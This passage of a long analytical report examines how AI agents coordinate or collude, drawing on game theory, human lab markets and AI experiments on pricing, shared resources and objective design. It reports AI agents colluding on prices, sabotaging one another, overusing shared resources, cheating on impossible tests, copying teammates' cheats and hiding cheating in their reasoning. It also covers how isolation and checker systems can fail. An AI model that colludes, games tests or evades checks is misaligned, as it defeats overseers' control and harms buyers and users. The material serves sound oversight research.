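Suppose A breaks the restraint in every round. In the first round B has seen nothing yet and acts as it would have anyway. After *t* rounds, the probability that B has seen anything different from what it would otherwise have seen is at most *t*η. If *M* is the gap between A's best and worst payoffs in a round, B's reaction costs A at most *t*η*M* in the next one. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones discounted by δ, the cost is at most

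η*M* × δ/(1 − δ).

If A gains more than this on average by breaking the restraint, B can't deter it with a silent threat. Awaya and Krishna's bound rests on the same reasoning, and their later paper, *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019), extends the bound beyond pricing. It shows that players who can't communicate can only reach payoffs at which nobody would gain more than a certain margin by switching to one fixed choice. The margin depends on the discount factor and the quality of the players' signals.

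In the example of two systems and one resource, suppose each system can draw between 3 and 4.5 units but no longer sees the yield exactly. Payoffs then range from 13.5 to 20.25, so *M* is 6.75, and A gains 2.25 by drawing 4.5 while B draws 3. Silent restraint at 3 units each requires 2.25 ≤ 6.75ηδ/(1 − δ), or

η ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, η must be at least 3.7 per cent.

Now suppose the two are sellers who each have either a good or a bad month. While both keep their prices high, they have the same kind of month 95 per cent of the time. If A secretly undercuts B, B's good months drop from 50 in 100 to 48, so η is 2 per cent, which is too small for silent restraint in the example. But A can also no longer tell from its own sales what kind of month B is having. If both sellers have to report their month at the same moment, A's report will now disagree with B's about half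 the time instead of 5 per cent. A short price war after some of the disagreements therefore costs a cheat much more than it costs an honest pair.

Nobody has to verify the reports. An honest seller tells the truth because its own results that month are its best guide to what the other seller will report. Awaya and Krishna's model works the same way, since its firms' sales are closely correlated only when their prices are similar. The firms can come close to perfect collusion only if they talk. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2021) presents a simpler model in which long-term cooperation also requires talk.

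The result is weaker for patient sellers. At a daily discount factor of 0.9997, the minimum for η in the example falls to about 1 in 10,000, although one day's sales also reveal less than a month's. Awaya and Krishna hold the discount factor fixed, and their bound shows when silent collusion must fail but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds otherwise. The bound also doesn't cover sellers that overcharge by mistake, like those whose price trials happened to move together, because they aren't responding to a threat.

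### Laboratory markets with and without chat

Talk can also help sellers who already see each other's prices. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had 168 students play firms that sold an identical product and saw all prices after every round. A firm could charge any whole number from 0 to 100, production cost nothing, and all 300 buyers went to the cheapest firm. The selling price therefore equals the industry's profit as a percentage of the maximum possible.

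Most groups played 29 rounds in silence and then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. Any promises they made were not binding. The table gives average selling prices for six groups of each size, leaving out the first five rounds.

| Firms | Silent | With chat | Added by chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
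| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

All 24 groups charged more once they could chat. The usual theory doesn't predict this, because unenforced promises don't reduce the temptation to undercut. In that theory, *n* firms can sustain high prices with a grim trigger, in which any undercutting ends cooperation for good, if the discount factor is at least (*n* − 1)/*n*. Chat doesn't change that threshold. From the 21st round of each phase, the experiment continued with a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83, which serves as the discount factor. That is below the 0.875 that eight firms would need, yet groups of eight with chat charged as much as pairs without it.

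Chat seems to have helped the students agree on a price and settle disputes. It can't have helped mainly by exposing cheats, as it does in Awaya and Krishna's model, because the students could already see each other's prices. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) separated two kinds of information that firms might exchange. Sharing verifiable facts about past conduct (hard information) raised prices only slightly, while sharing unverifiable statements about future conduct (soft information) raised them substantially. An operator who can't cut a link may therefore gain a good deal by restricting it to records of past conduct, though perhaps less in markets where sellers can't see each other's prices.

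When firms could not communicate, prices fell close to cost in groups of four or more, but two firms still charged half the maximum price. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, studied markets where firms choose quantities instead of prices and also found that two firms collude more easily without communication than larger groups do. They suggest that firms in such markets may have little reason to form a cartel because they can already earn high profits without one.

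Cutting communication also achieves less when a group has already talked. Fonseca and Normann let six further groups of four chat first and then took the chat away. The average price in these groups fell from 89.0 to 67.0, compared with 6.0 for groups of four that had never talked. Practice doesn't explain the difference, because groups with no chat in either phase averaged only 5.7 in the second. Prices in the groups that had talked drifted down after the chat ended and varied a lot from group to group, but 24 rounds without chat didn't undo the effect of the earlier talk.

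When an operator cuts the link between AI agents, it can also erase their memories, which a laboratory can't do with students. But a habit of looking for other agents may survive in the model itself, as OpenAI found when it wiped its package store.

### Adding and removing a channel between AI agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar market for AI agents. Three to eight agents sold a product that each could buy for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public listings board.

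Anthropic counts the second result as collusion but doesn't report how high the matched prices were. Sellers with identical costs and products also end up charging the same price when they compete hard, and here that price would be just above 10. The experiment does show that agents will use a public board to follow one another. Measuring how much of the overcharge remained without the private channel would require the average price with and without it, as in the student markets.

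*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives exact effect sizes, but for a smaller change. Its agents share a public channel and work as a team, for example by dividing software jobs among engineers with different skills. In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents also got a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of 19 models ten times with the private channel and ten times without it.

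The study measured both what the agents said and what they did. Another language model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised this score by an average of 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). To measure actions, the study calculated how much each agent lost by not choosing the best job for it, given what everyone else did. The pair's advantage is how much less it lost than its teammates. This advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. It rose for 11 of the 19 models, about what one would expect if the channel had no effect.

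The rater may also have scored some ordinary teamwork as collusion. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues present as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent only tells its partner which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicates. On one of the three scales they averaged, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

Changing the instructions had a clearer effect on the conversations. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the collusion score rose by at least 1 point for 15 of the 19 models, compared with 2 of 19 when they only added the channel. The pair's advantage also rose for 15 models. For one model, GPT-4.1-mini, the channel alone produced a significant advantage across 50 paired runs, but the researchers had picked that model because it had already shown a large effect.

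Every group could talk in public throughout, so the experiment measures what a private channel adds to an open one. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. Their results give an operator little reason to expect that closing one private channel will change what a well-instructed team does.

### Many different systems

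Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion among capable AI systems is fragile. It gets harder as the systems become more numerous and differ more in knowledge, abilities and roles, and a developer can arrange all of this. The developer can train systems separately, reward some for finding faults in others' work, limit what they can say to each other and give them no memory of earlier tasks. People could then use very capable systems to check one another without having to trust any one of them.

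Suppose a plot fails if any one of *n* systems refuses to take part or reports it, and each does so with probability *r*. If the systems decide independently, the plot survives with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 12 per cent for 20 systems when *r* is 10 per cent. If the 20 are copies that all decide alike, the probability is 90 per cent, the same as for a single system. Adding systems therefore makes a plot more likely to fail only to the extent that their decisions can differ.

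Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks such schemes will fail once the systems are capable enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that such systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that a group of them could probably behave like a single agent even if people tried to play them off against each other. This would extend Hofstadter's argument about twins to systems that aren't twins. Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014 that this is possible in principle. Programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma even when they differ, because each can prove that the other will cooperate if it does.

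Present-day experiments are mostly relevant to Drexler's side, and they only partly support him. Lee's market with one model from each of four companies was close to competitive, and Keppo and colleagues' language model never settled on a common price with a Q-learning algorithm. But another of Lee's mixed markets came close to monopoly profits. Fonseca and Normann's students had different personalities and no common training, yet groups of eight kept prices above half the maximum when they could chat for a minute each round. Diversity and large numbers seem to protect against coordination much better when the systems can't talk, so isolation has a place in Drexler's scheme even if it isn't enough alone.

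None of this tests Yudkowsky's reply, which is about future systems that understand one another far better. The copies of GPT-5.4 mini that crowded onto one road couldn't even predict themselves. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, so we can learn little from the attack about whether different systems would work together. A developer can make the coordination Yudkowsky describes harder by keeping each system's code from the others, although systems might still learn a lot about each other from published descriptions and the text they were trained on.

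### Why the commons needs talk

Cutting communication can break up a cartel, but it can also prevent fishing fleets from holding back, which the people who run them usually want them to do. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested how talking affects people's choices. Participants in groups of eight repeatedly divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more into it. Like the fishing fleets in the earlier example, each person gained by putting a little more into the shared resource than was best for the group.

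In the version with 25 tokens each, silent groups earned on average 21 per cent of the maximum possible from the resource. A single discussion raised this to 55 per cent, and discussions before every round raised it to 73 per cent, although these promises, too, were unenforceable. Punishment without discussion did worse than discussion alone. Silent groups whose members could pay to fine one another earned 37 per cent before the fines and fees were deducted and only 9 per cent afterwards. People who can't agree on what counts as overuse may well fine the wrong person or use fines for revenge.

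*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, put language models in a similar position in a simulation called GovSim. Every month, five agents draw on a shared resource such as a fish stock, and each has the goal of harvesting as much as it can. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the agents run on separate instances of one model, and they cooperate successfully if they keep harvesting without exhausting the resource.

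Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. Together they can take 50 tonnes a month forever, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The next month 20 remain and grow to 40, so in the third month there aren't enough fish for each agent to take 12 tonnes.

Piatti and colleagues found that agents overused the resource by 22 per cent when they couldn't communicate. Even when they could, all but the most capable models failed to sustain the resource, and the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't work out how greedy harvests would affect the resource over time. If so, communication lets agents agree on how much to harvest, but the amount they agree on may still be too large.

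Agents that can't communicate can't agree to limit their use of a shared resource, and each still gains by taking more. Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other means to coordinate flooded the system with requests, about 30 a second, to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a forum as a possible remedy but doesn't report the same test with one, and it warns that the result would depend on the agents' instructions and motives. In one of its repeated prisoner's dilemmas, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lost most of what they could have earned.

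Talk can also end an existing conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. None knew about the others at first. The copies soon took the interference for hostility and began to sabotage each other. In many of the runs that ended well, they left notes explaining their instructions, apologised, agreed to stop and asked a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or left the conflict unresolved, even though those models could also have left notes.

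Isolating agents can reduce the useful work they do, but by less than the raw totals from one experiment suggest. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part alone. The forum group found 266 flaws and the isolated group found 21, but the forum group also used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere in the projects. In the parts that both groups searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computation. They found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common, so an operator could reasonably use both methods.

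Nakamura and colleagues describe another drawback. When some agents spread false claims about their teammates, other agents that were only a step or two away from everyone else in the network often rejected the claims, because they could check them with someone nearby. Cutting links between honest agents can prevent this checking.

An operator can sometimes give agents the information they would have learned by talking, without connecting them. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues told each agent, before it chose its harvest, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average. The agents then had a common limit but no way to negotiate a different one. The commuting agents' trips also got shorter when each received a daily report of travel times, though a badly worded warning undid the gain.

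### When isolation is enough

Security researchers have moved data between computers that had no connection to each other, so physical separation does not guarantee isolation. If the separation holds, isolation prevents coordination under four conditions.

The systems must share no state that one can write to and another can read, such as a wiki, a package store or a list of past searches. They must also share no outcome from which one can infer what another did, which rules out a market with only a few sellers and visible prices. Noninterference requires roughly these two conditions once the outside world is included.

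The third condition is that the systems don't meet again. If they choose only once and at the same moment, neither can respond to the other, and a price or catch that both see afterwards comes too late to affect either choice. The condition also has to cover their successors, since new agents can carry on from old ones' notes, as they did on the German wikis. A model that keeps learning from its results can also carry what it learned in one round into the next, even if every copy starts with a blank memory.

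Finally, the systems must be dissimilar, because similar systems may make the same choices without any contact. This is the hardest condition to check. Buying from different companies and varying what each system is told both help, but neither guarantees that the systems will choose differently. Systems that talked before the operator separated them need particular care, since they can still follow an earlier agreement, as the students did.

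A sealed tender for a one-off contract can come close to meeting all four conditions. Each bidder's agent reads the tender documents, submits one bid and sees no one else's, and the agents come from different developers. Even then, the buyer should avoid publishing a budget of exactly a million pounds, because that figure could be a focal point. If the same firms bid against each other every month and the buyer announces the winning price each time, the second and third conditions fail, and the arrangement starts to resemble the markets with visible prices.

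An AI system that checks another's work can't meet the first condition, because it has to read what the other wrote. That work is itself a trace, and it could contain a message for the checker. An operator can keep two checkers from seeing each other's verdicts, but both will still have read the same file.

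## Changing the systems' objectives

Isolation removes AI systems' means of pursuing their objectives together but leaves the objectives unchanged. An operator can instead leave those means in place and change the objectives, so that the systems either have no reason to coordinate or coordinate on something people want. For example, the operator can rely on two checkers that have read the same file as long as neither gains anything by passing bad work.

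### Three changes to the example

In the example of two systems and one resource, the systems can hold each other to 3 units each if they are patient enough, with a discount factor of at least 0.53. If the operator trains both to value only the current round, their discount factor is 0, so later punishment doesn't deter them and both go back to drawing 4. Copies that reason as Hofstadter proposed could still choose 3. This change benefits buyers in the market, but it also returns the fleets to overfishing.

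Fleets need a different objective, such as the total yield. If both systems value *X*(12 − *X*), where *X* is the total drawn, neither gains by drawing more once *X* is 6, because that would lower the yield. But 3 and 3, 1 and 5, and 0 and 6 all add up to 6, so the systems still have to settle on a split. If both expect to take the larger part of a 4–2 split, they draw 8, and if both expect to take the smaller part, they draw 4. Either way the total yield is 32 instead of 36.

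Watching the yield doesn't necessarily help. Each system's best reply is to draw 6 minus the amount the other draws. If A and B both start at 4, they both cut back to 2, then both return to 4, and keep alternating, like the copies of GPT-5.4 mini that changed roads every day. If they moved only halfway to the best reply, they would each reach 3 in one step. A single message would also work, so the operator should leave the channel open in this case.

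For sellers, total yield is the wrong objective, because it is what a cartel maximises. An objective that protects buyers has to include their gain, which is *X*²/2 in this market. The sum is

*X*(12 − *X*) + *X*²/2 = 12*X* − *X*²/2.

Its derivative, 12 − *X*, equals zero at *X* = 12. The price is then 0, the same as the cost of production, so the sellers' margin is zero.

| Both systems value | Total drawn | Combined payoff | Buyers' gain in the market |
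|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, with lasting restraint | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| Own payoff, current round only | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Total payoff of both | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| Total payoff plus buyers' gain | 12 | 0 | 72 |

The last row is best for everyone taken together and worst for the sellers, who couldn't pay for a factory out of it.

### Paying each system for what it adds

A system rewarded for the group's total has trouble learning from that reward when many other systems also affect it. If fifty lakes have two fleets each, and every fleet is rewarded for the combined catch from all fifty, a fleet that improves its fishing may still see its reward fall because of bad weather on another lake.

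In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy now usually called a *difference reward*. Each system's reward is the group's total minus what that total would be without the system, which is calculated by setting the system's own contribution to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. They called it the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been if he had never lived.

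In the example, the total with A is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), and the total without A is *x*₂(12 − *x*₂). Subtracting gives A's reward:

*D* = *x*₁(12 − *x*₁ − 2*x*₂) = *x*₁(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) − *x*₁*x*₂.

The first term on the right is A's own payoff. The second, *x*₁*x*₂, is the amount by which A's drawing reduces B's payoff, since each of B's *x*₂ units is worth *x*₁ less when A draws. A therefore receives its own payoff minus the reduction in B's.

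This brings A's interest into line with the joint one because the total without A doesn't depend on *x*₁, so any change in *x*₁ changes *D* and the total by the same amount. If B draws 3 and A goes from 3 to 4.5, A's own payoff rises by 2.25, from 18 to 20.25. But B loses 4.5, so the total falls by 2.25. A's difference reward also falls by 2.25, from 9 to 6.75, so A has no incentive to draw the extra amount, even without a threat of punishment.

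Wolpert and Tumer call a system of rewards *factored* if no agent can raise its own reward by a change that lowers the total. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that a reward is factored if it equals the total minus any quantity the agent can't affect. The total itself is also a factored reward, but a difference reward is usually much easier to learn from. In the fifty-lakes example, the catch from the other 49 lakes appears both in the total and in the total without A, so it cancels out of A's difference reward. A difference reward can also require less information. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that rewarding every router in a large network by total performance means telling each one the throughput of the entire network at every step.

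With difference rewards, A's best reply in the example is still 6 − *x*₂, so the two systems still have to settle on a split. The result also depends on what the chosen total includes. If it leaves out the buyers, difference rewards will train two sellers to behave like a monopolist.

### What a short-sighted seller has to know

Making sellers short-sighted should lower prices to the one-round equilibrium only if the sellers can find it. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) built pairs of sellers that cared only about current profit and didn't remember past prices, so neither could threaten the other. The products were identical and cost 2 to make, and buyers would pay up to 10. The equilibrium price was at most 2.13, but over 1,000 runs, one type of seller ended up charging a median of 8.39 and never less than 4.65.

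Like the sellers that Calvano and colleagues studied, these sellers kept an entry for each price and updated only the entry for the price they had just charged. The entries started between 10 and 20, but no seller could earn more than 8, so at first every price earned less than its entry and the seller switched to another. Eventually both happened to charge the same price, say 8.34, and split the buyers for a profit of 3.17 each. If every other entry had by then dropped below 3.17, neither seller changed its price again. Charging 8.24 would have won all the buyers and earned 6.24, but the entry for 8.24 had fallen in earlier rounds when the rival was cheaper, and it stayed low because neither seller tried that price again.

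Asker and colleagues then let sellers work out, after each round, what every possible price would have earned against the rival's price. Now the entry for 8.24 rises as soon as the rival charges 8.34. All runs ended at an equilibrium price, after about 115 rounds instead of several thousand. This requires sellers to know demand fully, which few do, so Asker and colleagues also tried sellers that knew only that demand doesn't rise when the price does. The table gives median prices for two sellers, except where it gives a maximum. The sellers in the last column could also respond to the previous round's prices.

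| What a seller learns from each round | Values current profit only | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the price it charged | 8.39 | 10.00 |
| The same, knowing that demand doesn't rise with price | 3.84 at most | 7.50 |
| Profit that every price would have earned | 2.13 | 6.25 |

A seller charges a competitive price only if it is short-sighted and also learns well. A short-sighted seller that learns badly still charges about four times its cost, and a patient seller that learns well charges three times its cost.

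Calvano and colleagues found that sellers without memory made little more than the competitive profit, even though these sellers also updated one entry at a time. The difference probably comes from how much the sellers experimented. Calvano and colleagues' sellers experimented over hundreds of thousands of rounds, while Asker and colleagues' normally tried new prices only when the old ones earned less than expected. When Asker and colleagues added random trials for 10,000 rounds, the median fell, but only to 4.15 at the highest rate. Adding competitors helped more. The share of runs that ended above equilibrium dropped from 100 per cent with two sellers to 72 with three, 20 with four and 12 with five.

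Real pricing software probably falls between the top and bottom rows. Asker and colleagues note that even a simple shopkeeper who sees what sells at one price draws conclusions about other prices.

### Warnings and penalties for language models

A language model takes part of its objective from its instructions, and Fish and colleagues showed that seemingly harmless changes in wording can change prices substantially. Keppo and colleagues tried an instruction to avoid collusion that didn't specify how. Two patient sellers then charged an average of 1.04, 29 per cent below the one-round equilibrium price. Short-sighted sellers with the same instruction charged 28 per cent below it. Buyers benefit from such low prices, but a firm losing that much profit will soon rewrite the instruction.

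*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with a financial penalty. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the same two prompts. In one condition, Garra added two sentences to the prompt saying that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. In another, Garra left the prompt unchanged but subtracted a penalty from the profit each seller saw. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The sellers didn't know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed the penalty.

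The index in the table is 0 at the equilibrium price of 1.47 and 1 at the monopoly price of 1.92.

| | Price, first prompt | Index, first prompt | Runs above equilibrium, first prompt | Price, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |

Under the first prompt, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge, and the penalty removed most of it. For a third intervention, Garra changed the market instead of the objective by adding a seller that picked random prices close to 1.47. All fourteen pairs, seven with each prompt, then charged less than the new market's equilibrium price.

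Garra rightly calls these results exploratory, since they come from only one model, with seven runs per condition. The significance tests compare the two prompts but not the warning and the penalty, so the gap between 1.58 and 1.51 could be due to chance.

The penalty also worked better than Garra's formulas imply. Under those formulas, two sellers that both charge 1.65 keep about 26.9 a round after the penalty, compared with 22.3 at the equilibrium price. A pair that understood the penalty would therefore still want to keep the price above equilibrium, though below the monopoly price. Perhaps these sellers lowered their prices because the penalty builds up over several rounds, so they saw their profit fall while charging the same price. A more capable model might work out which higher prices are still profitable after the penalty.

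### Tests that reward only success

A test also sets an objective. Suppose a pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and a task is impossible to solve honestly but cheating has a probability *p* of producing a pass. Honest work then scores 0 and cheating scores *p* on average, so cheating is the better strategy however small *p* is. This holds for every agent with such a task, so thousands of isolated agents can acquire the same motive to cheat without communicating, and each can use anything another discovers. On the board that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved.

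If an accurate report that the task is impossible earns *r*, cheating is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *r*. The report has to be accurate because, if any report of impossibility earned *r*, an agent with a modest chance of solving a hard task would do better to declare it impossible and stop. Someone therefore has to know which tasks are impossible, and for ExploitGym even the developers had only a rough estimate.

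In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. In the harder collection, where tasks involve many files, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of tasks with two contradictory answers.

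Zhong and colleagues then told models to submit a short phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks dropped from 54 to 9 per cent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, dropped from 49 to 12 per cent. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly. The instruction had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

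Changing the prompt's wording also reduced cheating, but less reliably. On the simpler collection, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test, instead of asking it to pass all tests, cut cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. On the harder one, switching from a loose to a strict prompt cut it only from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting models try again after a failed attempt raised average cheating from 33 to 38 per cent, which fits the idea that agents cheat when honest work fails.

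The instructions offered the models a way out but no reward for taking it, so these figures don't show what would happen if developers rewarded accurate reports in training. Defective tests may also have affected the figures. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the harder collection, had to leave out 54 of 348 tasks of one type and 66 of 348 of the other because the altered test files didn't work properly.

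Agents also cheat on tasks that are possible to complete honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates from 21 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The agents cheated least, at 16 per cent, on a task whose data contained nothing to learn, so the failure of honest attempts can't fully explain the cheating. Telling agents to keep their results valid lowered the overall rate by about 6 percentage points, but raised it for one model. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of work, reports that current models still cheat often, despite considerable efforts to stop them.

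### One sentence about what counts as success

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied groups of agents using programming problems that each had a faulty test. Agents were told not to cheat on the test and could report the fault instead. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so nobody had anything to copy.

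Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents that worked alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence. A statement about what counts as success was therefore enough to lead agents to cheat independently of one another.

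When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The agents could still have reported the fault instead. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

These results make it risky to rely on a low rate of cheating per agent. If 16 agents each independently have a 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69 per cent. If each has a 33 per cent chance, the figure is over 99 per cent. One cheat may be enough to lead the other agents to cheat too, if they can see it. An operator who improves the objective should therefore also control what agents can see of each other's work.

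Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, though the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid also notes that another team found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Owners who prefer the old objective

OpenAI ran both ExploitGym and the agents tested on it, so it could have changed what the test rewarded without asking anyone. But fleets and sellers usually have different owners, each of whom sets its own system's objectives.

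Suppose A's owner changes A to value the total payoff while B still values only its own. A then draws 6 − *x*₂, and B draws (12 − *x*₁)/2. Both equations hold only if A draws nothing and B draws 6. The resource is healthy and yields a total of 36, all of which goes to B. The table shows each owner's earnings in a single round for each pair of objectives, assuming an equal split when both systems value the total.

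| | B values the total | B values its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A values the total | 18 and 18 | 0 and 36 |
| A values its own payoff | 36 and 0 | 16 and 16 |

A's owner earns more by leaving A's objective unchanged, whatever B's owner does, but both owners would earn more if both changed their systems' objectives. The owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Difference rewards don't resolve it, because a system given these rewards also draws 6 − *x*₂. Fleet owners still have a common interest in a binding agreement.

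Sellers don't have even that. If both systems are holding back at 3 each, making them short-sighted costs each firm 2 a round. Buyers gain 14, but they have no say in how either firm trains its software. A firm that changes alone does worse. If A draws its best reply to what B drew last time, B can draw 6 in every round and push A down to 3. B then earns 18, as before, and A earns 9. Separate owners therefore need an agreement they can enforce, or someone with authority over all of them, to change the systems' objectives.

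### Stated and learned objectives

Even a single owner can only state an objective, reward it and hope that the system learns it. Asker and colleagues' sellers had the right objective for a competitive market and still charged about four times their cost. Vaid's agents were all instructed not to cheat. Training against bad behaviour can also teach a system to hide it. As Vaid recounts, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when developers penalised models for reasoning that revealed cheating, heavily trained models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

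Owners therefore need to observe what a system does in situations where different objectives lead to different choices. In the example, a system that draws 3 next to a partner that draws 3 might value the total payoff, or it might be a patient system drawing 3 to keep a profitable arrangement going. Fixing the partner's draw at 5 distinguishes the two. A system that values the total payoff will draw 1. A short-sighted system that values its own payoff will draw 3.5, one that follows a grim trigger will draw 4, and a seller that counts the buyers' gain will draw 7.

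Such a test covers only the situations the owner thought of. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna would have looked fairly safe to anyone who tested them alone, without the sentence about acceptance and without showing them a teammate's cheat.

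## Governing a shared resource

Owners who won't change their systems' objectives can still agree on rules for the resources those systems share. People have long needed rules like these for *common-pool resources*, such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater. It is hard to keep users out of these resources, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others.

### Overuse without a plan

In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why fishing fleets earn so little from waters that nobody owns. Boats keep joining as long as the catch covers their costs, and each one reduces the others' catch, until the surplus the fishery could have produced is gone. Adding more systems to the example of two systems and one resource has a similar effect. When *n* systems each value only their own payoff, each draws 12/(*n* + 1) units. Two systems earn 32 in total, five earn 20 and ten earn about 12,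 although the resource could yield 36 however many share it.

None of the systems plans to overuse the resource. When a system draws one more unit, it lowers the yield on every system's units but takes account only of the loss on its own. The more systems there are, the more of the loss falls on others.

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. In his example, herders share a pasture open to all. Each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedies were private property or rules backed by coercion.

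Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often make the rules for using it themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, villagers could send only as many cows to the shared alpine pasture as they could feed over the winter. The shared pastures that lasted had defined members and rules, which Hardin's pasture lacked.

AI agents with no rules can overuse a shared resource too. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with a surplus by day and a demand at night. The agents could draw on a shared reserve, which refilled more slowly once it ran low. Each agent's goal was to keep its own supply going, and none could communicate or see what the others drew.

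Models from three companies preserved the reserve as long as combined demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that rate, they all overdrew the reserve. By rounds 5 to 7 in the 20 per cent condition, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, which left less electricity for the same agents later.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would sustain the reserve, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the agents' behavior. The agents behaved more like users who give later rounds much less weight, although their instructions were to keep their supply going.

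### A charge and a quota

Suppose the two systems in the example direct fishing fleets, and a harbour authority charges 3 for every unit they draw. A now earns

*x*₁(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) − 3*x*₁ = *x*₁(9 − *x*₁ − *x*₂),

so it does best with *x*₁ = (9 − *x*₂)/2. By the same reasoning, B does best with *x*₂ = (9 − *x*₁)/2. Both equations hold only when each draws 3, the amount that maximises their joint payoff. The charge works because it equals the harm to the other fleet. When B draws 3 units, each extra unit that A draws lowers the value of all three by 1.

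The fleets can reach this outcome without exchanging messages. They also don't need to negotiate a split, as they did when both valued the total yield. If both start at 4 and each keeps choosing its best reply to the other's last draw, their draws go to 2.5, then 3.25, then about 2.9, and settle at 3.

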